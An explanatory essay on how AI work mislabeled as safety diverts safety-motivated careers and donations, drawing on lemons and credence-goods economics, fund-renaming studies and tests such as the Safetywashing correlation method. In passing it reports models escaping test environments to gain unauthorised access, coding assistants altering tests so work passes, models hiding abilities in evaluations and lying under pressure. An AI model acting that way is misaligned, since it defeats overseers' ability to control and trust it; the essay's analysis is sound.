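# How mislabeled AI safety work misdirects people and money meant to reduce catastrophic risk

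## The people, money and job titles involved

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work concerned with harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field grew out of the worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Some people choose their jobs, and some donors give money, to make such a catastrophe less likely. People and money with that purpose are *safety-motivated*.

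A job, team, paper, grant or company has a *safety label* when somebody describes it as AI safety work. It is *mislabeled* if the work mainly makes a product dependable for its customers or makes the underlying model more powerful, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. *Diversion* happens when people motivated by safety, or money meant for it, move into mislabeled work because of the label.

### Catastrophic risk and why people plan around it

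The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is the best-known short version of the worry. In a single sentence, AI experts and public figures say that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

One route to catastrophe is misuse, for instance by someone who gets an AI system to help make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The other much-discussed route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed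 where they have the opportunity. Some experts find outcomes as bad as extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would allow it. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

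The size of the possible harm and the timing are two reasons to build a career in AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good through their work, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and made it its main focus in 2025. Its staff thought that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental work) could plausibly arrive by 2030, that few people had worked on the risks, and that there was still time to influence the outcome before laws and norms became fixed.

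Coefficient Giving (2025), a large grantmaker, argues that a frontier company benefits from a more capable model almost at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly fall on other people. It concludes that competing companies spend too little on safety and that philanthropy can fill the gap. This argument applies only to work that no customer will pay for. It gives donors no reason to help fund a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, because the company selling it already wants to reduce them.

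### From an introductory course to a job

The usual first step is a free online course. BlueDot Impact runs several, from an introduction of about two hours to courses of eight weeks or more with weekly seminars. *Programs Directory*, one personal guide for newcomers, puts these courses first because nearly every later programme is more selective. People who want technical jobs may then attend a bootcamp such as ARENA or ML4Good to improve their engineering, or join SPAR, a part-time remote programme where they do research under a mentor.

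The next step is a mentored fellowship. MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the main fellowships, accepts about 4–7% of applicants. Its Autumn 2026 fellows receive $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to train more people. The fellowship lasts twelve weeks, and about three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS selects them based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the first phase.

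MATS screens for motive as well as skill. It describes reducing catastrophic AI risks as its only goal and wants applicants who are committed to that rather than to a general career in AI. Someone who finishes the program may have spent a year or more preparing to reduce the risk, often on charitable money, so a safety label on a vacancy matters a lot to them when they look for a job.

For the last step, people use job boards, including those of 80,000 Hours and AISafety.com, and free career calls with several advisory groups. MATS also has a longer residency, and its *How it works* describes a placement desk that puts some residents in touch with employers. Many people skip the early stages, including senior engineers and policymakers who arrive in mid-career. The paths in 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* include advocacy, computer security, grantmaking and "fieldbuilding",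 which means recruiting and training people for the field.

### Who hires them

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) covers most of the main employers:

- *Frontier companies* build the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading examples with safety teams of their own. They pay very well, and their staff can experiment on models, and with amounts of computing power, that outsiders may not be able to get.
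- Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Other nonprofits, Redwood Research and FAR AI among them, do safety research more broadly.
- Government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have research and policy jobs, and both struggle to match company pay.
- Universities with relevant research groups include Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI hire people to study policy.

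80,000 Hours regards several kinds of job at frontier AI companies as aimed at catastrophic risk. Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what is going on inside it. Other staff write the company's rules for releasing models safely, or guard the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. 80,000 Hours also thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, from research on larger models to marketing and sales, mainly speed up the arrival of very powerful AI.

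### Who pays

The best-known philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has supported AI safety researchers and organisations since 2015, and its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so the couple's money helps pay for both research and advice on where researchers should work.

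Smaller donors often give through pooled funds, whose specialist managers choose the grants. In August 2026 EA Funds, which runs several of these, opened the Transformative AI Fund as its older Long-Term Future Fund closed. The new fund supports individuals and young organisations, typically with less than $150,000 each. The list of funders that MATS gives its applicants also includes Manifund, Founders Pledge, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute. Governments fund their own institutes, and frontier companies pay their own safety staff.

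EA Funds expects the field to receive far more money soon, much of it from people who grew rich through AI, and worries that too few organisations can put it to use. If that is right, many donors new to the subject will be looking for somewhere to give.

### Three kinds of work

*Risk-reducing work* is work whose main expected effect is to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. For example, a tester might question a new model before release to find out whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

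*Reliability work* makes an AI product behave as customers expect, so the product's maker has a commercial reason to pay for it. Suppose an airline's chatbot keeps inventing refund rules. An engineer makes it check the airline's rulebook before it replies, and the complaints stop. Such work can matter a lot. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. But they treat such failures separately from loss of control, which would require much more capable systems using their abilities to evade human oversight.

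*Capability work* is work expected mainly to make AI systems more powerful or to bring about powerful systems sooner. An engineer who gets a larger model to train on more data and chips is doing capability work.

*Dual-use research* plausibly lowers risk and raises capability at once. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind people prefer. 80,000 Hours notes that the technique has helped developers control their models and that many people count it as alignment research. It has also arguably sped up the whole field of AI, since a model that does what its users want is a more useful product.

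The phrase "AI safety" covers a wide range of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control and a chapter on building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems. Two employers can therefore both advertise an AI safety job in good faith, one for work on keeping control of future systems and the other for work on an airline's chatbot.

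Other, less innocent cases involve *safety-washing*, which means presenting work or an organisation as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. The word is modelled on *greenwashing*, which the forum essay *Beware safety-washing* traces to hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saved on laundry. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a narrower definition: misrepresenting capability improvements as advances in safety.

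### Why applicants and donors lean on labels

An applicant has to judge a job from the advertisement, a few interviews and whatever the team has published, and the projects a new employee will work on are often confidential. Talking to the staff helps somewhat. 80,000 Hours expects most of them to be honest, but people who work at a company tend to believe in its decisions, so a newcomer who listens only to them will get a biased picture. It recommends paying more attention to costly commitments, such as large expenditures, than to company statements.

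Individual donors rarely hear about small or new projects and, as EA Funds points out, tend to support whatever is easiest to find, which usually needs the money least. So donors leave the decision to specialists. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes pooled funds as generally the best way to support work on global catastrophic risks, because the field develops quickly and impact is hard to measure. Giving What We Can lists the Transformative AI Fund among the programmes it supports, but has not evaluated it yet and so leaves it off its recommended list.

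Donors who give through a specialist fund trust its managers as much as its stated purpose. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund decided to step back, they chose to close it because, according to *Closing the LTFF*, donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money as the donors intended. Specialist managers can read proposals, question applicants and compare projects, which gives donors some protection against misleading labels, but donors still have to judge the managers.

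These mistakes would matter less if results exposed them, as they do in some fields. Coefficient Giving also funds work against lead poisoning, where progress can be measured. In Bangladesh, researchers found lead in turmeric, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. No comparable test exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. For such goals, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates less useful for individual grants and relies more on intermediate goals and judgement.

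Experts also disagree about work that finished years ago. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on balance, but concedes that it is very controversial which research has lowered risk and which has raised it. A reader of *Beware safety-washing* objected to the comparison with greenwashing on similar grounds. Anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, the reader wrote, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, and an accusation of safety-washing may only mean that the accuser prefers a different approach. That is a fair warning about accusations, but an applicant still has to choose a job and may not find out later whether the choice was good.

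### Late 2026

The choice now gets far more public attention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of interest in AI risk in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction and the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that talk of "existential" risk had gone mainstream, while President Trump resisted the calls to slow down.

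Safety staff disagree about where they should work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly said the departing researcher was right and the company had no plan yet. In October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a deep learning pioneer who now runs a safety nonprofit, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies, though he acknowledged real reasons to stay.

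## When a false label causes a real loss

A safety researcher at Anthropic who is considering Bengio's request to leave has to compare the good they do there with the good they would do elsewhere. Judging the damage from a misleading safety label means making the same comparison, between what people did because of the label and what they would have done without it. If the label attracted nobody who cares about catastrophic risk, or only people who had no better way to reduce it, then it did not set back efforts to reduce that risk.

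### From a wrong label to a loss

Suppose a bank forms an "AI safety team" to stop its chatbot from misquoting mortgage rates. The team is mislabeled, but the label diverts only the engineers who joined because of it, hoping to prevent a catastrophe, and not those who simply wanted to work at a bank.

Diversion is *misallocation* when it results in less risk reduction than the choice the person or donor would have made with accurate information. Some diversion causes no such loss. If the misled engineer's only other offer came from a second bank with the same chatbot problems, knowing the truth would have made no difference to the risk.

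The size of the loss is a subtraction:

*loss = value of the use they would have chosen with accurate information − value of the actual use*

A "use" can be a year of a researcher's work or a $100,000 donation. Its value is how much a well-informed person would expect it to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, judging at the time of the choice. For a job, only what the person adds counts, so the value is lower if an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken the job. Pay and enjoyment are not part of the value, but they affect what the person would have chosen. For example, if a researcher would never have moved abroad, the false label did not cause them to miss a job there, however valuable that job was.

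Suppose a researcher could add 10 units of risk reduction a year (an invented figure) at a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They would choose that job if they knew the facts, but instead they take a company job labeled as safety work.

| Value of the labeled job per year | Loss per year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Some good, but much less than the alternative |
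| 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | Waste |
| −3 | 10 − (−3) = 13 | Harm |

At 2 units the job does some good and, considered alone, might look like a success. At 0 the researcher's year is wasted. At −3 the work raises the risk, perhaps by helping the company build a more powerful model sooner, and the loss of 13 consists of 10 units forgone and 3 units of damage. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by someone about to join a frontier company's safety team, mentions the danger that a company may use a researcher's work for publicity while the work does nothing for safety or improves capabilities more than safety.

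Waste and harm call for different responses. Leaving the job worth −3 helps by 3 units even if the researcher does nothing useful afterward, whereas leaving the job worth 0 helps only if they find something better to do.

Most of the loss in the table comes from giving up the alternative. If the nonprofit job had been worth only 1 unit, the three losses would have been −1 (a gain), 1 and 4. If the researcher had only a 50% chance of getting that job, and nothing useful to fall back on, the alternative would have been worth 5 and the losses would have been 3, 5 and 8. So a misleading label does the most damage when it misleads the people with the best other options.

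The subtraction covers only the people and money that moved. *Beware safety-washing* lists other harms, such as a false sense of security that leads people to prepare less for the danger. If a company looks safer because a respected researcher joined it, that effect is part of the value of the researcher's job. If the public would have felt just as reassured without the researcher, the reassurance is a separate harm caused by the label.

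### Hard cases

Some engineers knowingly take jobs training larger models and plan to move to safety research once they have the experience. No label has misled them, so the loss as defined is zero. Their plan may still be a bad one. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against all jobs at frontier companies, argues that anyone who can get hired there to do machine learning research is probably good enough to do it elsewhere, and that the companies have high turnover and offer little mentoring. If so, these engineers have misjudged the training on offer, and an accurate job title would not have corrected that mistake. "Accurate information" in the definition means a true account of the labeled job, not perfect foresight about a career.

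Sincere safety research is not mislabeled just because it fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a one in ten chance of producing a method worth 100 units and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is 10 units when a researcher joins, though nine times out of ten it will look like a waste afterwards. Counting those failures as losses would penalise the ambitious research that donors are supposed to fund. Likewise, a chatbot team that happens to discover a way to control dangerous systems was still doing reliability work when it hired people.

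This rule depends on a fair initial estimate, and people disagree about that too. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* holds that most safety work at frontier companies enables or excuses building more powerful models and doesn't address the hard problems. Someone who believes that will assign a negative value to jobs that the people doing them would rate at 10. Both can use the same formula and get opposite answers, so we can't tell from the definition alone who is right.

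If the company would have paid for the team anyway, the false label hasn't misdirected the company's money, which was never meant to reduce catastrophic risk, but it may have misdirected the people the company hired. A team that makes catastrophe less likely is accurately labeled as safety work, even if its employer profits from it or has other motives. An outside donation to such a team may still achieve nothing if the company spends less of its own money as a result, but that can happen even when the label is accurate.

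A false label can also do good. Imagine an engineer who worries somewhat about AI risk and is about to accept a job training larger models, which is worth −4 to risk reduction in invented units. They instead join a nearby "safety" team that really does reliability work, worth 0. Had they known what the team did, they would have taken the first job. The loss is −4 − 0 = −4, a gain of 4 units, so the mislabeling caused diversion but not misallocation.

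The engineer might also do some good there beyond the assigned work. A reader commenting on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about jobs at AI companies, suggested that capability researchers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried about it. The post's author wanted companies not to hire for nearly ceremonial safety roles, and to admit openly that they were being reckless. An estimate of the job's value should include both any influence the engineer has on colleagues and any false credit the company gets from having the engineer there.

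### How bad labels can drive out good work

False labels mislead people and donors, but they can also hurt organisations whose labels are accurate, much as bad used cars hurt the owners of good ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, set out to explain why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. Owners know whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars left on the market falls.

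Akerlof's model is an extreme case of this. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p* (up to 2), owners offer only the cars whose quality is below *p*, which average *p*/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 3/2 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of the price. At a price of 1, it is worth 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the better cars and the rest are worth about 0.56 on average. Buyers would overpay at any price, so nobody sells anything. If buyers could see the quality and had enough money, they would buy all the cars, at an average gain of half a unit per car.

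Akerlof concludes that dishonesty costs more than the sum of what cheated buyers lose. It also costs the honest trade that never takes place.

Applicants and donors give their time and money to work labelled AI safety. If they can't tell reliability work from work that reduces catastrophic risk, they will offer much the same for both. Reducing the risk may require a company to delay a release or give a safety team the power to stop one, while renaming its chatbot team a safety team requires almost no sacrifice. *Beware safety-washing* argues that a company has less reason to do the work if it already gets approval for the label. An organisation that does the work properly improves the reputation of everyone who uses the word "safety" but gets only a small share of the benefit. If enough donors feel cheated, that organisation may lose its funding along with the rest.

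Used cars are an easy case, because a buyer learns what a car is like by driving it for a year. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) sets out the usual scale. Ordinary goods, such as petrol, have well-known characteristics. People judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before buying, and experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence goods*, whose quality customers can't readily judge even after buying them. Car repairs are a standard example, because a driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed all the parts on the bill.

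Darby and Karni attributed the trouble to the same expert diagnosing the problem and selling the solution. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled two competing repair shops and found no equilibrium without fraud. They also cite evidence from real markets. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. In Athens, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way.

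Safety research resembles these services because the people who do it are usually also best placed to say whether it is needed. It is harder to check than a repair, because the donor can't see a result like a car that runs. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the research may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) considers letting customers judge AI systems by waiting for failures, and objects that some failures could be irreversible or catastrophic.

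Creane and Jeitschko (2012), in *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Unobserved Quality*, explain why such a market might not collapse visibly even if the problem is serious. They extend Akerlof's argument to credence goods, including products sold as "sustainable" or "fair trade", and give an example with ten sellers, half of them good. Good sellers have costs of 2.20, bad ones 1.50, and the market price is 2.25, so all ten make money. An eleventh seller would push the price to about 2.03. The good sellers would then leave, buyers would expect worse quality, and the price would fall to 1.50. A newcomer who can foresee this stays away. The market looks healthy and profitable, and the only symptom is that it has fewer sellers than it should. If AI safety worked like this, part of the damage would be good organisations that nobody founded, which would be very hard to count.

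### Where the comparison with used cars fails

In Akerlof's model, sellers know the quality of their cars, but safety researchers often don't know whether their work helps. Experts still argue, for example, over whether reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Akerlof's market works normally when buyers and sellers have the same estimate of each car's quality, even an uncertain one. Shared ignorance leads to bad bets, but it does not drive out good work in the way the model describes. The argument applies where insiders know something that applicants and donors don't, for example that management has told the safety team to spend the year on customer complaints.

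Good work should also disappear more slowly than good cars do. The owner of a good car keeps it if the price is too low, but someone who does research because they fear a catastrophe may carry on despite poor pay and little recognition, at least while they can cover their living costs.

A frontier company can pay far more for a mislabeled job than a nonprofit can pay for risk-reducing work, and some applicants may take the job for the salary even if they suspect the label is false. Better information would do little to change that. But employees see the work every day, so someone who joins to prevent catastrophes and spends six months on refund rules will probably notice, and can leave. For employees, the job is partly an experience good, meaning they learn its quality by doing it, while a donor who paid for the team may never find out that the label was false.

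*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (Emons, 1997) shows that sellers in a credence market can end up behaving honestly if customers can work out the sellers' incentives from things they can observe, such as prices and market shares. An applicant can do something similar by asking who would pay for the team's work if nobody cared about catastrophic risk.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and professional licences among the institutions that help buyers. A guarantee against catastrophe would be worthless, since nobody could collect on it. Reputation is more promising, and donors already rely on it when they trust the managers of a specialist fund. Certificates work if they measure the right thing. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose among AI systems without being shown which ones were bad. Even a simple badge could reduce harmful choices if it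 reliably identified the bad systems. But the experimenters could measure each system's accuracy, and no one has a comparable measure of a research team's effect on the chance of catastrophe. Creane and Jeitschko point out that many certificates cover a producer's inputs or training rather than the quality of the result. A certificate that a safety team has twenty staff and a large computing budget would have the same weakness.

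### What happens when investment funds change their names

The theory assumes that people respond to labels they can't or don't check. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money, are a good place to test this because they publish their holdings and how much money comes in.

In *Changing Names with Style* (2005), Cooper, Gulen and Rau studied funds that changed their names to match a fashionable investment style. Over the following year, these funds took in 28% more money than otherwise expected, but their performance did not improve. The gain was similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name. If investors had been responding to a new strategy, funds that changed only their names should have attracted less money.

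PLANSPONSOR's *Mutual Fund Name Change May Equal Gain* (2004) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered 296 funds with an average of $299 million each. A year after any kind of name change, the average fund had about $65 million more than it would have had under its old name, or over $19 billion across the sample. Over that year, the renamed funds did 2.3% worse than others that held similar stocks. Advertising didn't account for the inflow, since funds with no advertising budget also gained money. The timing of the name changes wasn't random, because the funds had been losing money to competitors in the year before, with an excess outflow of about 5% according to Rau, which gave their managers a reason to try a new name.

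Rau and Cooper found that when companies took internet-style "dotcom" names during the boom, their shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement. The effect was similar regardless of how much the company had to do with the internet. After the crash, companies gained by dropping "dotcom" from their names.

A sustainability rating is a closer parallel than a fashionable investment style, because a safety-motivated donor wants something other than to make money. In March 2016 the financial research company Morningstar gave more than 20,000 US mutual funds, with over $8 trillion between them, one to five globes for the environmental and social record of the companies they held. The worst 10% got one globe and the best 10% got five. Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, treated the launch as a natural experiment, because the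 ratings repackaged public information and the funds themselves had not changed.

Before Morningstar launched its globe ratings, money flowed at similar rates into funds that would later get high and low ratings. Over the 11 months after the launch, five-globe funds gained about 4% of their size and one-globe funds lost about 6%. Hartzmark and Sussman attribute $24 billion to $32 billion of inflows and $12 billion to $15 billion of outflows to the globes. Ratings of two, three or four globes had no significant effect on flows. Morningstar also published each fund's detailed score and percentile rank, but investors largely ignored them. Institutional investors responded much as others did, which is a reason not to assume that professional grantmakers are immune to the influence of labels.

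The five-globe funds did not earn better returns in those 11 months. But when Hartzmark and Sussman showed the ratings to MBA students and online participants, both groups expected funds with more globes to earn more and be less risky. Participants who cared about environmental or social factors put more into five-globe funds than their expectations about returns and risk could explain, so some people will pay for a good cause based on a symbol. The study doesn't show that the symbol misled them about sustainability, since the globes did reflect what the funds held.

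Studies of funds renamed to signal a good cause are less clear-cut. *Greenwashing with Style* (2023) examined 2,292 name changes related to environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing and found an extra inflow of about 14% over a year. On average the renamed funds did improve on ESG measures, so many of the new labels were at least partly accurate, but retail investors put in money whether or not their fund had improved. *Renaming with purpose*, by Gibbon, Derwall and colleagues, studied similar changes between 2016 and 2022, across 740 retail and 317 institutional share classes, and found only mixed evidence that renaming brings in money. In the working-paper version, the effect appeared significant for funds based in Europe.

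Moving savings between funds takes a few minutes, and most investors never speak to the manager. Someone choosing a job talks to the team and may take months to decide, so the percentages from finance don't apply to careers. They are a better guide to small donors, who also choose quickly from a list of names.

Warning labels also affect where people invest. *The Exclamation Mark of Cain* studied an Israeli rule that made certain funds add an exclamation mark to their names to signal risk. Net flows into these funds fell significantly, mainly because fewer retail investors, including those who had taken financial advice, bought in. The funds' managers then took on more of the risk that the regulator had wanted investors to notice.

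## Telling risk reduction from reliability and capability work

Applicants and donors who distrust a safety label have to judge the work itself, because they have nothing like the list of holdings that lets investors check a fund's name. They can ask whether a measure of safety just tracks how capable a model is, whether the company would do the work anyway to sell its product, and whether the work helps safety more than capability. Each of these tests gets some cases wrong.

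### Does the score just track capability?

Researchers often measure progress with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models. Suppose a company reports that its new model beats the old one on a safety benchmark. If more powerful models always score higher on that benchmark, even when their developers ignored safety, the company may only have built a more powerful model.

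Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, worked out a way to detect this:

1. Collect the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that the models' average is 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. Otherwise the benchmarks with the most widely spread scores would dominate.
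3. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. Each model's value on this sum is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score, rank them again by the safety benchmark, and compare the rankings.

A model's capability score is *w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …*, where *z₁*, *z₂* and so on are its rescaled benchmark scores and the squares of the weights add up to 1. The benchmarks mostly rose and fell together, so this one sum captured about three quarters of the variation. A single number would be a poor summary if some models were good only at mathematics and others only at general knowledge.

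The comparison in the last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is

*ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))*

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for capability. If the safety benchmark ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9, so the benchmark tells us little that the capability score didn't. If it ranks them 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

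Scores on TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark, had a correlation of about 0.8 with model capability. The benchmark consists of questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. Doing well requires factual knowledge, and more capable models have more of it. Scores on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, also correlated strongly with capability, as did scores on tests of how much people like a chatbot's answers.

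Two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy gave very different results. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, correlated almost perfectly with the capability score. Calibration error, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, correlated only weakly with it. The difference arises because the Brier score also rewards a model for being right more often. For example, a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05 (lower is better).

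Some problems got worse as models became more capable. For example, they did better on questions about knowledge useful for building weapons, which makes them more dangerous. A strong negative correlation between capability and safety is a reason to do more safety work, because making models larger won't fix the problem by itself.

The results depend on which models the researchers include. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, the largest models they tried were generally the least truthful, because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. Three years later the relationship had reversed. Someone who applied the test in 2021 would have concluded that TruthfulQA measured something that would not improve as models became more capable.

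The test also evaluates a benchmark rather than the projects that use it. A researcher might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and TruthfulQA could measure the improvement. To check, the researcher would have to measure the model's capability before and after the change.

Ren and colleagues go further and define AI safety research, within machine learning, as work on goals that can be separated empirically from general capability. This is a choice about how to use the term "safety", and if more capable models are safer in some respect, the public benefits whether or not the work that produced them counts as safety research. But a donor who wants to fund neglected work has little reason to fund something that companies will get by making their models larger.

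*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, tried to separate honesty from accuracy by first asking models what they believed, then pressuring them to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models that did well on truthfulness tests lied readily under pressure. These results support the original criticism of TruthfulQA, but they are not an independent check because the criticism and the benchmark share a first author.

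### Would the company do it anyway?

Frontier AI companies have an obvious reason to stop a chatbot from inventing refund rules. They have much less reason to find out whether a model would hide its abilities during an evaluation, at least if no customer ever notices. The commercial test is based on this difference, and applying it means working out what a company would pay for if its managers, customers and regulators cared only about the product.

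Companies often have commercial reasons to do some of the work that reduces catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that business customers will accept a model that gives dangerous instructions in one out of every thousand attempts to trick it, but keeping the risk of a catastrophe low requires one in a million. The company will pay to reach one in a thousand to satisfy its customers. A safety team adds to what the company would have done anyway only if it gets the rate lower than that, so an applicant needs to know the team's target as well as its subject.

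A company may eventually need to solve a problem for its customers but solve it only after releasing a dangerous model. Work that brings the solution forward by a year is then valuable, but work the company would have done a month later anyway adds almost nothing.

Work can pass this test without being useful. A badly designed study of a danger that doesn't exist would pass, because nobody would pay for it. Work that fails the test can still be useful, because profit and safety sometimes require the same thing. For example, a company that protects its model's weights from competitors also protects them from criminals. Coding assistants are a less clear case. Some of them alter the tests that are supposed to check their work, which annoys customers, so companies will try to stop it. But a system that cheats whenever it can get away with it would also be a serious danger if it were much more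 capable.

An applicant would learn more from how the company responds to the cheating than from the job title. The company could train the model not to alter that kind of test and end the work once complaints fall. Or it could investigate why the model cheats and check whether it still does so in situations that customers rarely encounter. Researchers are more likely to learn something about future systems from the second project, but the company can more easily cut it when money is short.

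### Does it help safety more than capability?

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed a stricter standard. They wanted safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and to minimize "capabilities externalities", the ways a safety project incidentally makes AI more powerful. A project that helps safety a little can fail this standard if it also adds a lot to capability, because it may leave the world worse off.

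One way to write the comparison is

*net value = s − k × c*

where *s* is a project's direct benefit to safety, *c* is how much it speeds up capability, and *k* is how much harm each unit of speed does. Suppose an ambitious project scores 5 on both *s* and *c*, and a modest one scores 2 on *s* and 0 on *c*. If *k* is 0.5, the ambitious project is better, at 2.5 against 2. If *k* is 1, the ambitious project is worth nothing and the modest one is still worth 2. They are equal when *k* is 0.6.

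Two well-informed people can therefore agree about what a project does but disagree about whether anyone should do it. Someone who thinks the world badly needs more time to prepare will choose a high *k*. Someone who thinks powerful AI will arrive at about the same time whatever safety researchers do will choose a low *k*, or argue that *c* is close to zero.

Sometimes researchers can avoid the dispute by splitting the goal into parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They counted calibration and honesty as safety goals but accuracy as a capability, because a model gets more accurate by understanding the world better. So a project to stop models from asserting things they believe to be false has a better claim to be safety work than a project to make them right more often. The MASK benchmark later measured much the same distinction between honesty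 and accuracy.

Other goals are harder to divide. To follow a complicated instruction, a model must understand it and be disposed to carry it out. Developers usually train both at once, and customers pay for both.

### The hard case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how difficult the balance is to judge, even years later. It was meant to deal with goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a rule. Developers use people's comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. A common version gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

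*1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training models with human feedback at OpenAI before it had much commercial use. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training. Late that year the company released ChatGPT, which used the same approach.

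By then the method failed the commercial test, since any company selling a chatbot would want it. It also did badly on the correlation test, because people tend to give higher scores to answers from more capable chatbots. But it is fairest to judge a project by what people knew when they chose to do it, and when Christiano began the work, it was not obvious that companies would soon want it.

Christiano defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He considered human feedback the simplest plausible way to train a system towards goals that are hard to specify, and thought researchers needed to get it working before they could study harder problems, such as supervising a model whose work people can't evaluate unaided. He also thought the research had sped up AI only slightly, because other people would have developed the method as models improved, and companies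 could have got part of the benefit from simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers. In his view, holding it back might even have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated what their models could do and progress would have come more abruptly later.

Critics reply that this underrates ChatGPT's effect on the industry. ChatGPT made language models popular with the public, and investors and rival companies responded by spending enormous sums. If human feedback brought that popularity and spending forward by even a year, it may have affected the race between companies much more than it affected any particular model.

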